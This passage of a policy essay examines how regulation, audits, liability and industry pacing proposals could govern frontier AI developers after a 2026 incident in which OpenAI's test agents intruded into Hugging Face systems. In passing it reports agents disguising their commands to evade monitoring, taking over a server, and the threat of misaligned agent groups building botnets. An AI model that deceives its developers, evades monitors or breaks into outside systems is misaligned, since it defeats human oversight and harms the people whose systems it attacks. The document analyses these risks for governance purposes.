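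Measure 8.3 covers all three parts of risk culture, and its anonymous surveys could reveal problems that policy documents would not. But the items it lists are examples, so a company could argue that it promotes a healthy culture in some other way. The Code also doesn't set a minimum score for the surveys.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed. Signing is weak evidence of what a company does in practice, since xAI accepted the commitment on risk culture and still got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later.

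The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). To penalize a company that neglected its risk culture, the AI Office would have to show that the company had also breached a legal duty under the Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risk.

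Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their agents' intrusions, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office's questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. No enforcement beyond such requests is publicly known.

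Constantin adds that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover these cases because it exempts research and testing. If they are right, the EU's strongest rules don't apply to the stage at which OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite warnings. But signatories of the Code promise safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle", which starts well before release, and one of the models in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product.

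The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have run out on 25 July. The report must eventually include a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. But a company needn't report a near miss that doesn't lead to a serious incident, so the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May would probably not have required a report.

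### California and New York

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own safety framework. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

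The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
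|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main targets | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
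| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These fines are tiny for a frontier developer. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $900 million. The state laws work mainly through the risk of a lawsuit in which the attorney general could demand internal emails. A manager who ignores the published framework creates that risk, which gives employees a stronger argument for following it. But the company can reduce the risk by promising less, so the law could reward vague frameworks.

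SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't qualify on that basis. It might qualify under a separate provision for models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring. That provision applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, but it's debatable whether the case met both conditions.

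In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order challenging state laws like these. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the challenge depends on the courts and Congress. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation.

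### The White House accord

The federal government's approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. First, the company has internal controls on models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking outside systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

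The accord contained no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

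The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The government's AI task force can add some pressure. It has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

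The accord could still change research norms. A permanent team assigned to look for failed controls would have had reason to ask why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. The accord has a weaker effect on incentives, because a company that complies takes on the burden of doing so, while one that doesn't loses only some reputation. The accord also leaves open a later law based on the same four layers, which may be its most important provision if Congress acts.

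### Three lines of defence

Both the accord and Measure 8.1 resemble the three lines of defence, a model that banks and many other large companies use. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023).

The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, such as researchers who train models and the managers above them, and they are responsible for keeping that risk acceptable. The second line is the risk, security and compliance specialists who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit. Its staff work for the company but take no part in managing risk, and they report to the board instead of the executives whose work they check.

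For the alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI let the test continue, the first line would be the researchers running the test, and the second would be security staff with a rule for when to halt it. Internal auditors wouldn't handle the alert, but a few times a year they would review a sample of old alerts, including closed ones, and ask who had closed them and why. If they had done so that spring, they might have told the board that no rule for halting a test existed.

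In a second paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors would give the board a more accurate picture of risk and could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett admits that internal audit creates friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can spot a practice that doesn't work. For example, an auditor trained to check expense claims might not see why a message board between AI agents matters.

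British banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, but a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that they had created a false sense of security. The lines had blurred, and the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them. AI companies would have the same problem if the researchers behind the best model could overrule the auditors. A board can lower that risk by deciding the chief auditor's pay and dismissal itself, which changes the auditor's incentives as well as the company's formal structure.

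### Outside auditors

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their careers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organisations with access to confidential information also check developers' safety claims. These outside auditors would examine the whole company, including how it deploys models internally and makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

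The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the organisation. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
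- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust, but nobody can carry out such an audit yet.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

At AAL-1, an auditor might confirm that a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted attacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could also find out whether the company runs that monitor on its research models and how it handles alerts overnight. An AAL-2 audit of OpenAI would cover its safeguards and its staff's decisions, which METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion could not cover.

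Auditors would examine culture by interviewing staff and reading governance records. They could, for example, compare an engineer's memory of an objection with the minutes of the meeting that dismissed it. Brundage and colleagues count culture among the parts of a company that change slowly and need a thorough review only periodically. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously track systems that change quickly. This schedule seems sensible in normal times, but a company can lose many of its most cautious employees within months.

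*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists on ways to reduce such risks. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before deployment would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. However, these were opinions about a practice that hardly existed. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that could sell audits or insurance, so they have an interest in audits being adopted, though that doesn't make them wrong.

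### Liability and insurance

Audits find problems, but a company also needs a reason to fix them. If it had to pay for the harm its models cause, it would save money by preventing accidents. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, whereas under strict liability the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful.

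The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so it wouldn't help a company such as Hugging Face. It also doesn't cover an internal research model that nobody has put on the market.

Liability also deters less when the potential damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion in damage and could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is only $500 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $2.5 billion but the company's expected bill by only $250 million, so a company that considered only its own costs wouldn't buy it.

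The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After a smaller accident, courts could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. If the conduct had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the punitive damages would be around $1 billion. This would make near misses expensive for a company while it can still learn from them. But a court would have to settle on a probability, and leading AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

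Insurance makes a company pay each year for a distant risk. In the example above, a fair premium for $50 billion of cover would be $500 million, and an insurer that trusted the company's new safeguards could cut it to $250 million. A safety team could then point to a saving in this year's budget. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy frontier AI, and to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from ordinary policies.

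But insurers don't always watch their customers closely. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied the insurance that covers directors against shareholder lawsuits and found that insurers did little to monitor or improve the companies they covered. Insurers of AI developers would also have almost no past catastrophes on which to base their prices.

American nuclear power has a more promising arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, every operator in the country owes more than $150 million for each of its reactors. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in the others' safety. A similar rule would give AI developers a financial reason to worry about careless rivals. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, so the public would still bear much of the cost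 of a very large accident.

Liability can damage research norms too. A victim's lawyer could use an email warning that a test lacks proper monitoring as evidence against the company, so the company's lawyers may encourage staff to raise such concerns by telephone. Lawmakers could limit this effect by protecting prompt internal reports from use in court while leaving companies liable for ignoring them, but this is hard to do when the report is the proof that managers knew about the problem.

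### Do the rules just produce paperwork?

JPMorgan Chase had risk officers, internal auditors and detailed limits in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6.2 billion. A US Senate inquiry found that their unit had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. In January, the unit was over one limit until the bank adopted a new formula that roughly halved the measured risk. An AI company could similarly replace a test that its model is about to fail.

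AI companies can comply with rules on paper by writing policies they don't intend to follow. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers a model document based on the EU Code and SB 53, including a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. The template is useful to companies that intend to follow it, but it also lets others produce a respectable policy quickly.

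But rules can change conduct when somebody checks the work itself. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar ones they hadn't chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries, and they found no sign of lost jobs. Inspectors of AI companies could plant a realistic false alert and time how long staff took to stop the test. Paperwork can also help investigators after a failure. The Senate could reconstruct JPMorgan's decisions because the bank had recorded each breach.

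### Do auditors go soft on the companies that pay them?

The evidence for this objection is strong. Investors paid Standard & Poor's for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared its ratings with those of Moody's, which had already made the switch, and found that Standard & Poor's ratings rose after the change. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts.

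Under the White House's deadlines, each developer hires its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. If one auditor in five is lenient, a company that approaches five has about a 67% chance of finding at least one who is.

Changing how auditors are paid seems to help a great deal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI company's culture is harder to judge than a plant's pollution, but auditors have the same motive to please a client.

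Brundage and colleagues propose several of the same protections, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States created after Enron to oversee accounting firms. They don't settle who should pay for audits, and say only that the industry should urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. The best-tested alternative is a central fund like Gujarat's.

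### Do regulators know enough?

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when regulators don't know enough to check a company's safety work. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the regulator hadn't known enough about the new flight-control system to assess it independently.

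The EU could face the same difficulty. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to assess models from companies that can each put hundreds of far better-paid engineers on a single problem.

Governments can hire or borrow some of the expertise they lack. The UK AI Security Institute found behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that any serious safety assessment should include, though the institute's own July incident shows that expert testers also make mistakes. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Many important checks also need less specialist knowledge than a capability test. For example, an inspector who doesn't know how to train a frontier model can still ask why a test resumed two days after staff found that agents had taken over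 a server.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally stations at least two inspectors permanently at each nuclear plant, where they can watch daily work and talk to operators. Placing two at each of the accord's six companies would take twelve people, who would need both technical skill and protection from political pressure. Staff at the American government's centre for AI safety and standards have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concerns that this threatens the centre's independence.

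The nuclear industry also polices itself, which partly makes up for what regulators don't know. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, grade each site, and chief executives learn one another's grades. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to about one in 1990, although better equipment and training required by the regulator also contributed.

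The White House accord, under which companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, could grow into something like the nuclear institute. But the electricity companies of the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so operators lost nothing by helping each other become safer. AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want a rival's engineers inspecting their research. The nuclear institute could also rely on a regulator with the power to shut a plant that ignored its advice, but the accord has no such regulator.

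## Could shared limits make safety depend less on each developer?

The White House accord could work as intended at five of its six companies and still not prevent a catastrophe at the sixth. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless fifth has a 10% chance, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 13.5%. Halving the risk at each careful developer lowers that total only to 11.8%, while cutting the careless developer's risk to 1% lowers it to 4.9%.

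A shared limit would stop every developer at the same point, including one whose staff are convinced it is safe to continue. Most limits proposed in 2026 were forms of pacing, which means slowing frontier model development so that safeguards can keep up.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories feared that recursive self-improvement, in which each generation speeds up work on the next, could outrun people's ability to understand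 or control the results.

The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind, or about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their employees based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). xAI was missing, which matters because a shared limit is most useful if it covers the developers with the weakest safety records.

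Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The letter had such broad support partly because its request was modest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thought the letter went about as far as it could without losing important signatures.

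### What company leaders proposed

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A few days later, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the proposal, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, and also said that one of OpenAI's main goals was to build an automated AI researcher. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman suggested a US-led forum in July. The forum would offer the technology to countries and companies that followed its rules, which would give them a reason to join.

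On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* the warning that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so they depend on watching what it does, and Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Pachocki wanted policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

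In the same essay, Pachocki explains that OpenAI continues to automate AI research because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. Even a chief scientist who is very worried about the risk may therefore feel unable to slow down alone.

Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable but changed position during 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was now speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned group could do. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about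 these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally.

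Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted AI companies to agree on such limits and have safeguards in place before each increase. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. Their proposal was less detailed than Amodei's and did not mention a role for government, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report.

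### What would a limit measure?

A shared limit must be based on something measurable, and the main options are a model's capability, the evidence that it is safe, and the computing power used to develop it.

Capability is most closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and better models score lower. According to 凤凰网科技, Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses much of the gain from letting a model reason before it answers. OpenAI's published figures also came from its own private code, so outsiders couldn't check them.

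A limit based on evidence of safety would let companies advance as fast as they could prove their safeguards worked. This would reward good safety research, but someone would have to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. A government reviewer would face the same ambiguity Anthropic faced with Claude Opus 4. Giving the reviewer the decision would still help, because the reviewer wouldn't have a product to launch.

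Computing power is the easiest to count. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. They would cap that share at 15% and move the rest to uses such as serving customers and safety research. The company could still earn money from many of its chips, which would reduce the cost of the cap.

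A company could evade the cap by labelling capability research as safety research, so auditors would have to understand individual projects. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If researchers learned to train equally good models with half the computing power, a 15% share would achieve as much as 30% did before. And if a company doubled its chips, the number it could use for capability research under the cap would double too.

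Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would instead have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day version and had postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a specific incident.

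The AI Futures Project, to which Larsen and Dean belong, has estimated how much time each measure would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the first three figures below, and Larsen and Dean give the last:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
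| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement | About a year |

The six-week postponement gains so little because the company's other research continues. All the figures are uncertain and depend on the group's model of how AI speeds up research. But they differ enough to suggest that a visible sacrifice, such as a late launch, can be a poor guide to how much a measure slows development.

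Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland is less critical, pointing out that even a short wait gives a company practice. Larsen and Dean don't expect their proposal to be enough either, and would use the year it gains to set up something more durable.

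### Who checks, and what starts and ends a slowdown?

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, as supervisors do at some banks. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised to match the commitment.

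International checks are harder, but they have a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. Data centres are also large and hard to hide. But the same chips can switch from running a chatbot to training a frontier model, so an inspector who counted them from outside couldn't tell whether a country was complying. Inspectors would need access to records of what the chips were doing, which both companies and armies would resist.

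*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes when the developers have dealt with the danger and met safety thresholds set in advance.

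If this scheme had been in force in August 2026, evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical could have halted work on similar models at Anthropic and Google too. OpenAI would have had less to lose by admitting the danger, because its rivals couldn't have used the pause to overtake it. A shared limit could therefore make companies more honest about whether their own models have crossed a threshold. But a company that had fallen behind might exaggerate a danger to stop the leader, so outsiders would have to run the tests or at least confirm the results.

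The rule for ending a slowdown is just as important. Amodei's waiting period would end on a fixed date unless a government agency extended it. Nobody would have to agree that the model was safe, but the period could end before anyone had fixed the problem. A slowdown that lasted until developers met a safety standard would avoid this, but it might never end if nobody could meet the standard. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism later unless someone works out good ones now.

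### Pacing, licensing or a ban?

Conditional pacing lets development continue until something triggers a slowdown. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. A ban forbids a class of systems. These approaches differ mainly when the evidence is unclear, because the developer can then continue by default under pacing but must wait under licensing.

Amodei's proposed law comes close to licensing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block public releases and internal training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. The government would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland still expects disputed judgements, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

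The US government used a rough version of this power in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that, with few published rules, it had Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A licensing law could make such decisions more predictable, but it would need a regulator able to keep up with AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to respond to AI.

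Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban gives a company's optimists the least influence, because they couldn't avoid it by arguing that their safeguards are good enough. But its effects would depend heavily on how lawmakers define precursors. A broad definition would outlaw useful existing systems, as Reason objects, while a narrow one would let companies build almost everything short of the forbidden system. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority.

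Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states get ahead. Their disagreement reflects different views of how long safety will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development.

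### Would China and open-weight models make limits pointless?

Bessent's objection that America can't pause because China won't has some merit. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public closed models as of 3 December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A limit on American companies alone might therefore delay a dangerous ability by only a few months.

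Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they learn from would be less advanced and there would be less to steal. Suppose American companies halve their speed. A Chinese rival three months behind would catch up in six months if it continued at full speed. If half its progress came from copying American models, that half would also slow by half, and catching up would take a year. Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that a US official called copying the main reason for China's gains, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

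According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would also use export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and argues that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. America's lead may be longer than three months, since its companies have stronger models that they haven't released. So the objection is weak against a wait of a few weeks or months, but strong against an American slowdown lasting years. Such a slowdown would need China's agreement, and the two countries have little trust in each other. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, and export controls are unlikely to change that view.

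An international limit would also have to cover open-weight models before their release, wherever developers train them. That would be controversial in the United States as well as in China. Willison notes that even Anthropic, which wants a crackdown on large-scale copying of American models, says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

### What the US and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had announced no limit on the development of frontier models and no inspections. At a summit in September they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that the break-in wasn't a deliberate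 attack.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

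Such talks can lead to binding limits, though perhaps slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within the next few years.

### Do defenders need stronger models?

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. Later, they may need AI to stop rogue agents or counter engineered diseases. But Pachocki warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

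How much a limit would hurt defenders depends on its design. A ban on training new models could leave them with outdated tools while attackers got better ones from developers who ignored the ban. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to build its successors, so security teams could start using the model immediately. A cap on capabilities research could even help them at first, because it would free computing power for customers.

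### Would an agreement be legal?

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break American antitrust law, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification. Even if a court did weigh a pause's benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a defence. In a case Felstead cites, engineers argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

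A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement with its competitors. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than a formal pact, though they might still be illegal. The features that make a pact credible, such as commitments, checks and penalties, also help prove that it exists. Since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, the best solution would be a law requiring every developer to stop at set thresholds.

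Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but supports a narrow one with conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. For example, companies might be allowed to discuss only safety tests and pauses, with officials present.

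### Who gains from limits?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leading company has an interest in a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's chips would have some of this effect. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for this research, while a start-up with 50,000 could use only 7,500. Setting the same maximum number of chips for every company would restrict the largest ones more, but it would also let rivals catch up, and models of AI races suggest that a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

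A proposer's self-interest is a good reason for governments to set the limits and for people without shares in the companies to check them, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Karpf notes that Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, so the idea appeals to some of Anthropic's competitors too.

Companies may also praise limits in public while lobbying against them. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, has accused OpenAI of doing this with outside audits. In November 2025 Bores became the first target named by Leading the Future, a political group whose major backers included Brockman. A year later Brockman joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence.

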